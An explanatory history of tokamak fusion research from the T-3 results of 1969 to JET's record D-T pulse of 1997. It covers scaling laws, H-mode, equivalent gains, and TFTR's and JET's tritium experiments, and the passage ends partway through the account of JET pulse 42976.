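T-3 was nearly built as a stellarator. Spitzer's stellarator had attracted the most attention at the 1958 Geneva conference, and Kurchatov urged Yavlinsky to build one instead of a tokamak. Yavlinsky asked Shafranov and Stanislav Braginskii to compare the designs. They argued that a tokamak of the same length could have a wider tube, so the walls would affect the plasma less, and that it could carry more current, which was then the only way to heat the plasma. Yavlinsky went ahead with the tokamak.

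At a conference in 1965, Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet programme, reported confinement times almost ten times the Bohm value. Spitzer, who reviewed the experiments there, replied that this did not yet prove that Bohm diffusion was absent. At Novosibirsk in August 1968, Artsimovich announced that electrons in T-3 and a smaller tokamak, TM-3, had reached more than 10 million degrees and that the plasma had stayed hot for 10 to 20 milliseconds.

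Many of the Western physicists did not believe the temperature. The Soviet team had inferred it partly from the pressure of the whole plasma, which they measured by how far the plasma pushed the magnetic field aside. A few very fast electrons could make that pressure misleading. Collisions slow faster electrons less, so the electric field that drives a tokamak's current can keep accelerating the fastest ones, which physicists call runaways. Jean Jacquinot, a French physicist who was there, remembered a heated argument in which Mel Gottlieb of Princeton told Artsimovich that he must have measured runaways, and that a wire in the plasma would remove them and lower the temperature. His account appears in *August 1968*, an article by ITER, the international project building a large tokamak in France. Valery Chuyanov, then at Artsimovich's institute, said in the same article that the team had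 deliberately announced lower figures than its instruments gave.

### The laser measurement of 1969

Artsimovich invited Sebastian Pease, the director of the British fusion laboratory at Culham, to send a team to measure the plasma's temperature with its own equipment. The British had spent five years developing Thomson scattering, a method that measures electrons directly. Electrons in the path of a laser beam scatter a little of the light. Their motion shifts the wavelength of the light they scatter, so the laser's single wavelength comes back as a broad band. The width of the band gives the spread of the electrons' speeds, and hence their temperature, and its brightness gives their density.

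Electrons at 1 keV spread the scattered light of a 694-nanometre ruby laser by about 60 nanometres to either side when the detector looks at right angles to the beam. A few runaway electrons would add a little light far out in this band but leave its main width unchanged. Bulk swirling of the plasma, which had misled the ZETA team, could not matter either, because it is far slower than electrons at 1 keV, which move at about 13,000 kilometres per second. The measurement was difficult because the signal was faint, with only about one photon in 75 billion scattering in each centimetre of plasma at T-3's density.

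Nicol Peacock, Derek Robinson, Mike Forrest, Peter Wilcock and a technician, Harry Jones, took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969. They opened the vessel to fit windows, set up vibration-resistant optical benches and steered the laser beam through the plasma, according to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*. The generators that powered T-3 shook the basement where the laser was to stand, because the sand under the concrete floor had sunk. The first unambiguous signal came on 22 July and indicated a temperature of 1 keV, according to ITER's *Science collaboration in the time of the Cold War*. By early August the team had fired the laser into 88 plasma pulses, most of them at around 10 million degrees.

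The team published its results in *Nature* in November 1969. *Measurement of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* gives electron temperatures from 0.1 to 1 keV at densities of 1 to 3 × 10¹⁹ per cubic metre, in agreement with other methods wherever the team could compare them directly. Chuyanov, who went to Culham in exchange for the British team, later recalled that the laser results were almost twice as good as the Soviet announcement, but the paper supports only the agreement between methods.

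The famous 10 million degrees was the temperature of the electrons. The current heats the electrons, which then heat the nuclei through collisions. The nuclei, which do the fusing, reached only 0.3 to 0.4 keV in T-3, or about 4 million degrees. Physicists from Leningrad measured this from fast neutral atoms that escaped the middle of the plasma. When the Soviet team ran deuterium in T-3 and T-4, they compared the number of neutrons they counted with the number expected from the measured temperature and density. Smirnov describes the result as the first sustained fusion neutrons from a stable ring of plasma, eleven years after the ZETA neutrons turned out to come from instabilities.

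T-3's energy confinement time was about 3 milliseconds, much shorter than the time the current kept the plasma hot. Bohm's formula gives 0.16 milliseconds for a plasma of T-3's size and magnetic field at 1 keV.

### The rush to build tokamaks

Princeton's rebuilt Model C, renamed the Symmetric Tokamak (ST), matched T-3's results within about six months. Other laboratories then built tokamaks. *50 Years of Fusion Research*, a set of lecture slides, lists eleven medium-sized tokamaks of the 1970s, including TFR in France, ORMAK at Oak Ridge, DITE at Culham, PLT at Princeton, and Alcator A and C at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their builders wanted to learn how confinement depended on size, current, density and temperature, and to test new ways of heating the plasma, driving the current and keeping out impurities.

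With few exceptions, institutes around the world stopped or drastically cut their work on other designs in favour of tokamaks, according to the Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *Festschrift für Klaus Pinkau*. They had good evidence for the choice, because independent teams had reproduced the T-3 results and the new machines kept improving on them. By 1974 TFR confined its energy for 19 milliseconds, six times as long as T-3, with nuclei at a temperature of nearly 1 keV.

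### Scaling laws

Tokamaks held their heat better than Bohm's rule predicted, but they still lost far more than collisions could explain. The theory of collisions in a ring-shaped field described the losses through the nuclei fairly well, but the electrons lost heat tens of times faster than the theory predicted because small-scale turbulence carried it outwards. Nobody could calculate how much heat the turbulence would carry, so designers of the next machine had to predict its confinement time from measurements alone.

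They collected pulses from several machines and recorded the energy confinement time τ together with the plasma's radius a, magnetic field B, current I and density n. Then they looked for the exponents that made a formula such as

τ = C × aʷ × Bˣ × Iʸ × nᶻ

fit the data best. The logarithm of the formula is a plain sum, so ordinary linear regression gives the exponents and the constant C. Soviet physicists made early fits of this kind from five machines, T-3a, T-4, TM-2, TM-3 and T-11. According to *Tokamak evolution and view to future*, the first such law, the "T-4 scaling", accurately predicted the performance of the next generation of tokamaks.

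By the late 1970s the favoured law was the Alcator-INTOR scaling, named after the machines at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and an international reactor study. In its simplest form, confinement time is proportional to density times the square of the plasma's radius:

τ ∝ n a²

If a designer doubles both the radius of the plasma and the radius of the ring, and keeps the density, temperature, field and safety factor the same, the confinement time and the triple product both increase fourfold. The plasma then holds eight times as much heat because it has eight times the volume, but it needs only twice the heating power because the confinement time is four times as long.

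If every dimension of a tokamak doubles while its magnetic field and safety factor stay the same, the formula for the safety factor gives twice the current. That current flows through four times the area, so each square metre carries half as much, and heating per cubic metre falls to a quarter. Because the volume is eight times larger, the total heating power doubles, as required.

Extrapolated to larger plasmas, the law implied that a reactor could be a reasonable size. TFR had a plasma radius of about 20 centimetres and a density of 7 × 10¹⁹. At a density of 10²⁰, the law gives a confinement time of two seconds, about what ignition requires, for a plasma some 3.5 metres across. Under Bohm's rule, the plasma would have to be over 90 metres across. But the law does not include temperature, and a plasma heated only by its current would still be at about 1 keV, far too cold to ignite.

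### High density in Alcator A and C

Under the same law, researchers could raise the density instead of the size. The Alcator group built small machines with very strong fields. For a given safety factor, the current through each square metre of plasma is proportional to the magnetic field divided by the radius of the ring. Alcator A had a field of up to 8.7 teslas and a ring only 54 centimetres in radius, so its plasma could carry about six times as much current per square metre as T-3's. At the same temperature, this current would produce about forty times as much heat in each cubic metre. A higher current density also lets a tokamak hold a denser plasma before it disrupts.

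In 1978 Alcator A reached a density of 1.5 × 10²¹, nearly seventy times that of T-3, with a confinement time of 20 milliseconds. The larger Alcator C at first disappointed its builders because its confinement time stopped rising with density when they fed in gas at the edge of the plasma. Firing frozen fuel pellets into the plasma made the confinement time rise with density again, and by 1984 the machine had reached 52 milliseconds at the same density as Alcator A.

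The product of this plasma's density and confinement time was 7.8 × 10¹⁹ m⁻³ s, about two and a half times the value needed for breakeven at 15 keV. But the plasma was still far from breakeven because its temperature was only 1.5 keV, well below the ideal ignition temperature of 4.3 keV.

A stronger current alone could not make the plasma hot enough for fusion. A plasma's electrical resistance falls as it heats up, roughly as the temperature to the power of 3/2, so a given current produces only about a thirtieth as much heat at 10 keV as at 1 keV. The current is also limited, because the plasma becomes unstable if the safety factor falls too low. To reach much higher temperatures, experimenters had to heat the plasma from outside with radio waves, microwaves or neutral beams.

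### The loss of confinement with outside heating

Powerful outside heating came into wide use in the late 1970s, and it made confinement worse. The more power experimenters put in, the faster the plasma lost energy. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics described this conclusion as depressing but unavoidable. The results removed the basis for the institute's planned Zephyr, a compact high-field tokamak meant to ignite, and seriously weakened hopes that JET, then under construction, would reach breakeven.

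In 1984 Robert Goldston of Princeton published a formula for plasmas with strong outside heating. For a round cross-section it gives

τ = 0.037 × I × R^1.75 / (a^0.37 × √P)

where τ is in seconds, the current I in millions of amperes, the heating power P in megawatts and the lengths in metres. Density has disappeared. The magnetic field appears only indirectly, because a stronger field allows more current.

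If the power quadruples, the confinement time halves. The stored energy is the power times the confinement time, so it only doubles. The triple product is proportional to the stored energy times the confinement time, so in a given machine it does not change. Outside heating could raise the temperature, which the Alcators badly needed, but it could not raise the triple product by itself.

Larger size still improved confinement. In Goldston's formula, the same doubling of both radii, at the same density and temperature, multiplies the confinement time by about 3.4 and the power needed by about 2.4. The main setback was that confinement started from a lower level.

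The earlier law went wrong because it was fitted to data from machines heated only by their own current. In such a machine, the heating power P is the current I times the voltage around the ring. Suppose this voltage is the same in every machine and confinement time is actually proportional to I/√P. P is then proportional to I, so confinement time is proportional to √I, and a formula without P fits every measurement perfectly. If neutral beams then raise the power tenfold at the same current, that formula predicts no change, but the true confinement time falls to about a third. More data from the same kind of machine would not reveal the error, because a regression can only separate the effects of quantities that vary independently in its data. A theory of the turbulence might have warned the designers.

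### H-mode

A fitted formula also cannot predict a state that is absent from its data, and one such state appeared in 1982 on ASDEX, a tokamak with a divertor at Garching near Munich. In most tokamaks of the time, the edge of the plasma touched a solid ring or block called a limiter. In ASDEX, the divertor's extra coils directed the outermost field lines into a separate chamber. The plasma touched a wall only in that chamber, and most of the impurities it knocked loose stayed there.

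At first ASDEX lost confinement under beam heating like every other tokamak. On 4 February 1982, Friedrich Wagner and his colleagues were running a series of beam-heated pulses with similar results when the plasma's behaviour suddenly changed. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics (2022) recounts that many of the physicists first suspected a dirty plasma and unusually large oscillations in its centre. Further pulses showed that the change was real and repeatable. It required at least 1.9 megawatts of beam power, a high enough density and a safety factor of at least 2.6. It did not happen when the plasma rested on a limiter.

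The confinement time rose to about twice its value in other beam-heated plasmas, close to what ASDEX achieved with current heating alone. Physicists named the new state H-mode, for high confinement, and the ordinary one L-mode, for low. At a given heating power, doubling the confinement time also doubles the stored energy, so the triple product rises fourfold. Later work showed that turbulence dies down in a thin layer at the edge of the plasma. The temperature and density rise steeply across this layer, so they are higher everywhere inside it.

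Princeton's PDX tokamak reproduced the effect after its team rebuilt the divertor to stop gas from flowing back into the main chamber. *Attainment of high confinement in neutral beam heated divertor discharges* describes the same signs of the change. The plasma in the main chamber grew denser, while the density and the hydrogen light in the divertor suddenly dropped. The confinement time rose almost in proportion to the plasma current. Instabilities at the edge or too much added gas could spoil the improved confinement, and even in H-mode, confinement worsens as the heating power rises.

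H-mode mattered most for the larger machines that followed. Until 1984 the highest triple products came from the Alcators, which heated their plasma only with the current running through it. The values below are from Wurzel and Hsu, whose 2025 figures for the two Alcators are somewhat lower than those in their earlier compilation. The triple product rose by a factor of about 6,000 from T-3 to Alcator C. Density rose by a factor of 67, confinement time by 17 and temperature by only 5.

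| Tokamak | Ion temperature (keV) | Density (m⁻³) | Energy confinement time | Triple product (m⁻³ keV s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, 1969 | 0.3 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 ms | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| ST, 1972 | 0.4 | 6 × 10¹⁹ | 10 ms | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| TFR, 1974 | 0.95 | 7.1 × 10¹⁹ | 19 ms | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Alcator A, 1978 | 0.8 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 20 ms | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Alcator C, 1984 | 1.5 | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 52 ms | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

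## How beam heating and tritium brought plasmas close to breakeven, 1978 to 1997

In 1978 the Alcator A tokamak reached a density times confinement time of 3 × 10¹⁹ m⁻³ s, almost exactly what breakeven requires at 15 keV, but its plasma was at only 0.8 keV. In the same year Princeton's PLT tokamak heated nuclei to 6.5 keV with beams of fast atoms, at a far lower density. Combining the two achievements took three much larger machines and most of two decades. TFTR in the United States produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power from D-T fuel, about a quarter of the power that heated the plasma. Physicists at JET in Britain and JT-60 in Japan calculated that their best deuterium plasmas would have passed breakeven if they had contained tritium.

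### Heating beyond the reach of the current

A current heats a hot plasma poorly because fast electrons pass each nucleus too quickly to be deflected much, so the resistance is low. A current of a million amperes per square metre, about what TFTR later carried, would heat a clean plasma at 28 kilowatts per cubic metre at 1 keV, but at less than 1 kilowatt per cubic metre at 10 keV.

A plasma at 10 keV with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre holds 480 kilojoules in each cubic metre. With an energy confinement time of one second, it loses 480 kilowatts per cubic metre. Impurities increase the resistance a few times over, but the current would still replace less than a hundredth of the lost heat, and the safety factor limits how much current the operators can drive.

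An accelerator can't fire nuclei straight into the plasma, because the magnetic field that holds the plasma's own nuclei in also keeps others out. Neutral-beam heating gets around this by turning the nuclei into uncharged atoms, which cross the field in straight lines. A source accelerates nuclei through a high voltage, 40,000 volts on PLT, and sends them through a cloud of gas, where many pick up an electron. Inside the plasma, collisions strip the electrons off again, and the field traps the fast nuclei, which give up their energy to the plasma in many small collisions. Larger and denser plasmas need faster atoms for the beam to reach the centre, so TFTR's beams ran at up to 120,000 volts.

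Some of the beam power never heats the plasma. In a typical 2-megawatt injection on PLT, the plasma's nuclei received 880 kilowatts and its electrons 570, according to Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory's *Annual Report* (1980). Much of the rest escaped with fast nuclei that either recaptured an electron and flew out or followed paths into the wall.

In radio heating, an antenna at the wall sends in waves that match the frequency at which nuclei circle the magnetic field lines, so a nucleus can gain a little energy on each turn. A deuterium nucleus in a field of 5 teslas makes 38 million turns a second. The field is stronger on the inside of the ring than on the outside, so the frequencies match only in a narrow layer, and the operators can choose where the heat goes. In PLT's first trials, at about 30 kilowatts, the waves heated a small proportion of protons mixed into the deuterium, and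 these protons warmed the deuterium by 0.08 keV. Later machines used megawatts of radio power alongside their beams.

### PLT's temperature record

PLT cost 14 million dollars and had a ring 1.3 metres in radius and a plasma 90 centimetres across. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built its four beam injectors. Two fired in the direction of the plasma current and two against it, so that the beams would not set the plasma spinning.

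Clean walls mattered as much as beam power. The team replaced tungsten limiters with graphite or steel ones because tungsten atoms radiate heat strongly. They also coated the vessel with titanium, which absorbs gas. These changes let them run at low density, where each nucleus received more of the beam power. The rise in temperature was proportional to the beam power and inversely proportional to the density. The nuclei reached 60 million degrees in the summer of 1978 and 75 million degrees, or 6.5 keV, in the autumn, with about 2.4 megawatts of beam power.

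Three measurements of the ion temperature agreed to within about 10 per cent. They used the energy of neutral atoms escaping from the plasma, the spread in the wavelengths of light from impurities, and the number of fusion neutrons. For the neutron measurement, the team fired ordinary hydrogen into a deuterium plasma. Fast hydrogen does not produce such neutrons, so they had to come from the hot deuterium itself. This method avoided the error that had misled the ZETA team. With deuterium beams, the output rose to about 10¹⁴ neutrons a second, but about 90 per cent of them came from reactions involving beam nuclei.

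*First Achievement of Fusion Temperature in a Laboratory*, a US Department of Energy page, gives 58 million degrees as the minimum temperature for ignition. By the ignition formula, a plasma at that temperature would need about five times the triple product required at 15 keV, so PLT's record met only one of the conditions for ignition.

Theorists had predicted that new instabilities would drain the plasma's heat at such temperatures, where collisions become rare, but Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory reported no extra heat loss in PLT and made optimistic predictions for larger machines. The beams, however, supplied only a few megawatts to a low-density plasma. Stronger beam heating soon shortened confinement times in every tokamak.

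In 1979, Murakami and Eubank, fusion researchers at Oak Ridge and Princeton, listed the existing records in *Physics Today*. PLT held the records for ion temperature and confinement time (100 milliseconds), and Alcator held the record for density times confinement time. No machine came near all three values in the same plasma.

### TFTR, JET and JT-60

Princeton began designing TFTR, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor, in 1974, four years before the PLT record. It was to be the first magnetic machine to run on equal parts of deuterium and tritium. The original plan called for 20 megawatts of beam heating for half a second, a plasma at 5 to 10 keV, and 1 to 10 megajoules of fusion energy per pulse. The beams would deliver 10 megajoules, so the target ranged from a tenth of breakeven to breakeven.

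In its public statements, the laboratory aimed for the upper end of that range. The *Annual Report* described TFTR as "designed for breakeven operation", with completion due at the end of 1981, and mentioned a further project to push it past breakeven. In January 1980, Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Lyman Spitzer Jr. \*38 and The Ultimate Energy Source* put TFTR's cost at 284 million dollars, about twenty times PLT's. TFTR produced its first plasma on 24 December 1982, a year late. It eventually had a plasma ring 2.6 metres in radius with a round cross-section 1.8 metres across, a field of up to 6 teslas and a current of up to 3 million amperes. Its heating systems eventually supplied 40 megawatts from beams and 11 megawatts from radio waves.

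JET's designers started work in 1973. *Mission and Highlights of the JET Joint Undertaking* (Jacquinot, Keilhacker and Rebut, 2008) puts the increase in plasma volume and heating power over the machines of the time at about a hundredfold. The ring was 3 metres in radius, the field was about 3.5 teslas, and the heating eventually reached 38 megawatts. The plasma was 2.5 metres wide and much taller, with a D-shaped cross-section. By the formula for the safety factor, a round plasma of that width could carry about 3 million amperes at a safety factor of 3. The D shape raised the design current to 4.8 million amperes, which improved confinement because the confinement time of a beam-heated plasma rises in proportion to its current.

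JET cost 198.8 million European units of account, or about 440 million dollars in 2014 prices, and first ran in June 1983. The objective its planners set in 1975 was to study plasmas in conditions and dimensions approaching those of a reactor, including how alpha particles behave and heat the plasma. The objective did not specify a gain, although many of the people involved hoped for breakeven.

Japan's JT-60 was meant to reach breakeven conditions, but in a plasma without tritium. Ishida's *JT-60U* records that the machine started in 1985 with ordinary hydrogen, which does not produce useful fusion reactions. A rebuild finished in 1991 let it carry more current and use deuterium. The rebuilt machine, JT-60U, had a ring about 3.4 metres in radius and a field of about 4 teslas.

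### Calculating the gain of a deuterium plasma

Of the three machines, only TFTR and JET could use tritium, and both ran on deuterium for years first. Physicists compared their plasmas with breakeven by calculating an equivalent gain. *Fusion energy production from a deuterium-tritium plasma in the JET tokamak* (JET Team, 1992) analyses the best example, a JET pulse from 1991, in detail.

At its peak this plasma gave off 4.3 × 10¹⁶ neutrons a second. At 7.3 MeV per neutron, which includes the energy of the deuterium reactions that produce no neutrons, the fusion power was 50 kilowatts. At 15 keV a deuterium nucleus fuses with tritium about 180 times as readily as it undergoes the neutron-producing reaction with another deuterium nucleus. Each D-T neutron represents 2.4 times as much energy, but a half-and-half mixture contains only half as many possible reacting pairs as pure deuterium. Together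 these factors multiply the power by a little over 200. Keilhacker, Gibson and colleagues (1998), in *High Fusion Performance from Deuterium-Tritium Plasmas in JET*, use 210, which gives a deuterium-tritium power of nearly 11 megawatts. The JET Team reached about the same figure by computer simulation, assuming 60 per cent tritium, the best proportion for that plasma.

Dividing 11 megawatts by the 14.9 megawatts of beam power gives 0.74, but the JET Team calculated an equivalent gain of 1.14 because it used a smaller denominator for some of the reactions. For reactions between nuclei of the hot plasma, which made up somewhat over half of the total, the team subtracted two quantities from the beam power. The first was the 6 megawatts that were still raising the stored energy, which left about 9 megawatts replacing losses. The second was the alpha heating that a D-T plasma would have supplied.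 These reactions contributed about 0.8 to the gain. For reactions involving beam nuclei, the team divided by the full absorbed beam power, which added about 0.3.

Heat escaping from the plasma made the tiles so hot that they released a burst of carbon, which the team called a carbon bloom, and the high performance ended little more than a second after full heating began.

### JET's first tritium, November 1991

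JET put tritium into a high-performance plasma for the first time on 9 November 1991. People had to enter the vessel a few months later to install a divertor, so the team limited the total number of neutrons to 1.5 × 10¹⁸ to keep the machine from becoming too radioactive. They had only 0.2 grams of tritium and could run only two pulses at full strength.

Fourteen of the sixteen beam sources fired deuterium and two fired tritium. The beams carried the tritium directly to the hot centre, where it was most likely to fuse, so the experiment needed less of it. The team had used earlier pulses, with a 1 per cent trace of tritium in one source, to test their instruments and their predictions of how the tritium would behave.

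In the better of the two pulses, the plasma contained 11 per cent tritium, and its fusion power peaked at 1.7 megawatts. The plasma released 2 megajoules of fusion energy over about two seconds. Detectors picked up the 14 MeV neutrons that only D-T reactions produce, and their number matched the simulation. About half of them came from reactions between nuclei of the hot plasma. Europhysics News (1998) describes this as the first significant amount of controlled fusion power and gives the gain, the ratio of fusion power to input power, as 0.12. The gain was 0.15 by the JET Team's definition.

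The same plasma would have done better with more tritium, but not as well as the deuterium pulse. The JET Team's figures for both pulses are below.

| | Best deuterium pulse | Pulse with 11% tritium |
|---|---|---|
| Beam power (MW) | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| Central ion temperature (keV) | 18.6 | 18.8 |
| Central density of hydrogen nuclei (m⁻³) | 4.1 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy confinement time (s) | 1.2 | 0.9 |
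| Triple product (m⁻³ keV s) | 9.0 × 10²⁰ | 3.8 × 10²⁰ |
| Measured fusion power (MW) | 0.05 | 1.7 |
| Calculated fusion power, best D-T mixture (MW) | 11 | 5 |
| Calculated gain, best D-T mixture | 1.14 | 0.46 |

The tritium plasma was less dense and contained more impurities, and an instability triggered its carbon bloom slightly earlier. Deuterium pulses varied in the same way, so tritium may not have been the cause. But the comparison shows that an equivalent gain taken from the best of many pulses is a poor guide to how a machine will perform in only two tries.

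The experiment also tested whether a laboratory could handle tritium safely. The team recovered almost all the tritium in the beam system and, within three weeks, about two thirds of the tritium that had entered the vessel.

### Equivalent gains above 1

JT-60U's results came from a different kind of plasma. Normally a tokamak's current is strongest at the centre, and the safety factor rises steadily from there to the edge. If the operators raise the current quickly while the plasma is heating up, the current does not have time to reach the centre. The safety factor is then lowest some distance from the centre, which is called reversed shear. Turbulence can die down there, creating a barrier that lets heat and particles build up in the plasma it encloses.

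On 31 October 1996 JT-60U reached an equivalent gain of 1.05 in such a plasma, with nuclei at 16.5 keV and a confinement time of 0.97 seconds, according to *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 39* (1996) from QST, the Japanese research body that now publishes the machine's records. The project's researchers wrote in *JT-60 Attains the Break-even Plasma Condition* that they had met their target. In 1998, with a new divertor, the machine reached 1.25, above JET's 1.14. The result was repeatable, with 15 pulses above 1 in that series, according to QST's *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 46* (1998). QST (1998) attributes the improvement since 1996 to a plasma about 10 per cent purer and a confinement time about 10 per cent longer.

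Nobody measured a gain of 1 in any of these plasmas. JET's deuterium pulse produced 50 kilowatts of fusion power from about 15 megawatts of heating, an actual gain of about 0.003.

The high values were also brief. QST's *JT-60U Experimental Report No. 53* (1999) reports that the equivalent gain of 1.25 lasted about 0.01 seconds, roughly a hundredth of the time the plasma took to lose its heat. JT-60U later held an equivalent gain of about 0.5 for 0.8 seconds, until the plasma's pressure exceeded the stability limit.

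Tritium might also change the plasma. TFTR obtained large improvements with reversed shear in deuterium, but Keilhacker and colleagues report that its team could not reproduce them with D-T fuel. Plasmas with tritium needed more heating power before the transport barrier formed. This raises doubts about JT-60U's highest values, which came from reversed shear, because JT-60U never used tritium. JET's claim was extrapolated from an H-mode plasma, and its team could test the extrapolation directly with matched pulses in 1997.

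Another weakness lies in how the beams heated the plasma. In JET's best deuterium pulse the nuclei were at 18.6 keV and the electrons at only 10.5 keV. Having hotter nuclei makes fusion more efficient, because only the nuclei fuse while both nuclei and electrons add to the pressure. Alpha particles, however, give most of their energy to the electrons. The JET Team calculated that the electrons received 260 of the 320 kilowatts of alpha heating in the tritium pulse. A plasma that relied on alpha heating would therefore lose much of the advantage of hotter nuclei.

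Despite these objections, the equivalent gains are evidence that two machines briefly came close to the density, temperature and confinement time that breakeven requires. They are weaker evidence of how a D-T plasma would have behaved in the same machines, and they are not evidence of a sustained gain.

### TFTR's supershots

In TFTR's first experiments with strong beams, confinement fell as the heating rose, as much as Goldston's formula had predicted. Part of the problem was deuterium that had soaked into the graphite limiter and was leaking back out as cold gas. In 1986 a group led by the physicist J. D. Strachan greatly improved confinement by running many pulses to drive this gas out before firing the beams. With little cold gas at the edge, the beams penetrated to the centre and supplied most of the fuel there, so the density peaked strongly in the middle. The nuclei became two to four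 times as hot as the electrons. Princeton called these plasmas supershots. That year their nuclei reached 20 keV, over 200 million degrees. Physics Today's *Princeton Tokamak Reaches Record Plasma Ion Temperature* (1986) reported that this was the first temperature in a tokamak high enough for a working reactor.

In 1986 Donald Grove, TFTR's project manager, expected to reach breakeven conditions in 1987 and to begin D-T experiments in 1989. Based on later deuterium supershots, *High Q plasmas in the TFTR tokamak* projects a gain of only 0.3 to 0.4, below breakeven, if half the beams were to fire tritium.

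TFTR began experiments with equal parts of deuterium and tritium (D-T) late in 1993. In 1994 a supershot heated by 39.6 megawatts of beams produced 10.7 megawatts of fusion power, a gain of 0.27. This was close to the gain projected from deuterium plasmas, which suggests that equivalent gains were a fair guide for supershots. Tritium helped a little, and *Overview of D-T results from TFTR* reports confinement times about 20 per cent longer than in matching deuterium plasmas. *TFTR DT experiments* gives the final totals as about 1,090 D-T pulses, which used some 100 grams of tritium and released 1.6 gigajoules.

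Physicists could first study large numbers of alpha particles in these plasmas. Hawryluk, Batha and colleagues (1998), in *Fusion plasma experiments on TFTR*, found that in quiet plasmas the alphas stayed inside and slowed down as theory predicted. At a gain of 0.27 they supplied only 5 per cent of the heating, so their effect was hard to see, but the electrons became hotter with D-T fuel than with either isotope alone. Part of the rise came from better confinement, and the rest was about what alpha heating should produce.

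One of the main worries about burning plasmas was that alpha particles might set off waves. In TFTR, these waves did not appear in supershots, but they did appear in plasmas with an unusual current profile, just after the beams switched off, at fusion powers as low as about 1 megawatt. They were weak and expelled no measurable number of alphas. Several such waves could overlap and do more harm in a larger machine, but TFTR could not test this.

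### Why TFTR missed breakeven

TFTR met its 1976 objective with a best pulse that released 7.6 megajoules. It did not reach a gain of about 1, which Hawryluk and colleagues describe as one of the more optimistic projections from the design phase.

Fusion power rises roughly as the square of the plasma pressure. Heat losses equal the stored energy divided by the confinement time, and the stored energy is proportional to pressure. The gain is therefore roughly proportional to pressure times confinement time, and TFTR fell short on both.

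TFTR's designers had no results from strongly heated plasmas to work from. Scaling up from the French TFR tokamak with the Alcator-INTOR law gives a confinement time of about half a second for a plasma of TFTR's size at a density of 10²⁰. Goldston's formula, fitted after the machine was built, gives 0.09 seconds at the current and beam power of the record pulse. The supershot reached 0.18 seconds, twice the value from Goldston's formula and about a third of the value from the earlier law.

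More heating could not fully make up for poor confinement, because a tokamak can hold only a limited pressure. The rule that theorists accepted during the design gives a limit for the record pulse of about 3 per cent of the magnetic field's pressure. The rule that Francis Troyon and others calculated in the early 1980s gives about half that. Supershots did not reach even the lower limit, because their pressure was concentrated in the centre, which makes a plasma less stable. The record plasma reached about 1 per cent before an instability cut its fusion power, and a burst of carbon from the limiter followed.

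The concentration in the centre also explains how TFTR exceeded one of its design predictions but still missed breakeven. Its fusion power density reached 2.8 megawatts per cubic metre at the centre, compared with an expected value of about 1, but averaged only about 0.26 over the whole plasma. The fuel around the hot core also needed heating but hardly fused.

A high triple product did not help much either. TFTR's best, 9.6 × 10²⁰ m⁻³ keV s, was twice the ideal breakeven value at 15 keV. But it applied only to the centre of the plasma, where the nuclei were at 43 keV, well above the most efficient temperature. The pulse that reached it produced 2.8 megawatts of fusion power from 17.4 megawatts of beam heating, a gain of 0.16.

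TFTR's round plasma and lack of a divertor limited how much it could improve. A D-shaped plasma can carry more current at the same safety factor, which raises both the confinement time and the pressure limit. A divertor makes H-mode much easier to reach. JET had both a D-shaped plasma and a divertor by April 1997, when TFTR closed after a budget decision. The closure left JET as the only machine able to run on D-T fuel.

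## How JET produced its record pulse in 1997 and what the record counts

On 31 October 1997 JET produced 16.1 megawatts of fusion power from deuterium and tritium, about 50% more than TFTR's best. The vessel was receiving 25.7 megawatts of heating at the time, so the gain was 0.62. Other accounts of the experiment give 0.64, 0.65, 0.67 or 0.95. Most of these differences come from rounding, but 0.95 is an estimate of the gain the plasma would have had if it could have held steady.

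Bursts of carbon from overheated tiles cut short JET's first tritium pulses in 1991. The team then installed divertors that could take the heat, but instabilities still limited the pulses. In deuterium experiments the team learned to delay these instabilities with a strongly shaped plasma, a high current and walls that gave back little gas, according to Keilhacker and colleagues.

### Loading the walls with tritium

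The plasma had to contain roughly equal amounts of deuterium and tritium, which the beams alone could not ensure. JET had run on deuterium for years, so its carbon tiles, like TFTR's limiter, kept releasing deuterium into the plasma.

To find out how much this mattered, the team fired 10 megawatts of beams into the machine while its walls were still full of deuterium, varying the beams from pure deuterium to pure tritium. The fusion power was highest with pure tritium beams, whereas it would have been highest with 45 per cent tritium if the beams had supplied all the fuel. Keilhacker and colleagues concluded that the walls and the gas supply provided about twice as much fuel as the beams. With deuterium in the walls and the gas, even pure tritium beams would therefore give a plasma that was only one-third tritium.

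The team therefore loaded the walls with the right mixture of deuterium and tritium before a high-power attempt. They first ran three to five pulses with little heating, adjusting the gas until the plasma contained about as much tritium as deuterium. They then ran one or two high-power pulses of less than half a second to set the starting density and the gas flow, followed by the full-length pulse. One of JET's two beam injectors fired tritium at about 155,000 volts and the other fired deuterium at about 78,000.

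On 22 September 1997 this procedure gave 12.9 megawatts, already more than TFTR had produced. Physics World's *JET sets fusion record* put the output at 60 per cent of the input power. "We hope to get more power," Martin Keilhacker, JET's director, told the magazine.

### Pulse 42976

The record came five weeks later, in JET pulse 42976. The operators drove a current of 4.2 million amperes through the plasma in a magnetic field of 3.6 teslas, which gave a safety factor of about 3.5 near the edge. They then heated it with 22.3 megawatts of neutral beams and 3.1 megawatts of radio waves tuned to a small proportion of ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the plasma. The plasma current added 0.3 megawatts, for a total of 25.7 megawatts.

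The plasma went into H-mode. An H-mode plasma usually sheds heat in regular bursts called edge-localised modes, or ELMs, which relieve the pressure at its edge. To get the highest fusion power, JET's physicists tried to delay these bursts as long as possible so that heat and density could keep building up. An ELM-free plasma cannot last, because the pressure at the edge climbs until the plasma becomes unstable. In JET this usually happened one or two seconds after the heating began.

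For more than a second, nearly everything rose together. The temperature of the nuclei levelled off at about 28 keV, or 325 million degrees, and that of the electrons at about 14 keV. The stored energy kept climbing at about 10 megawatts, two fifths of the heating power, and reached 17 megajoules, more than any magnetic machine had held before. The heat of the plasma itself made up 13.6 megajoules, and fast nuclei from the beams held most of the rest.

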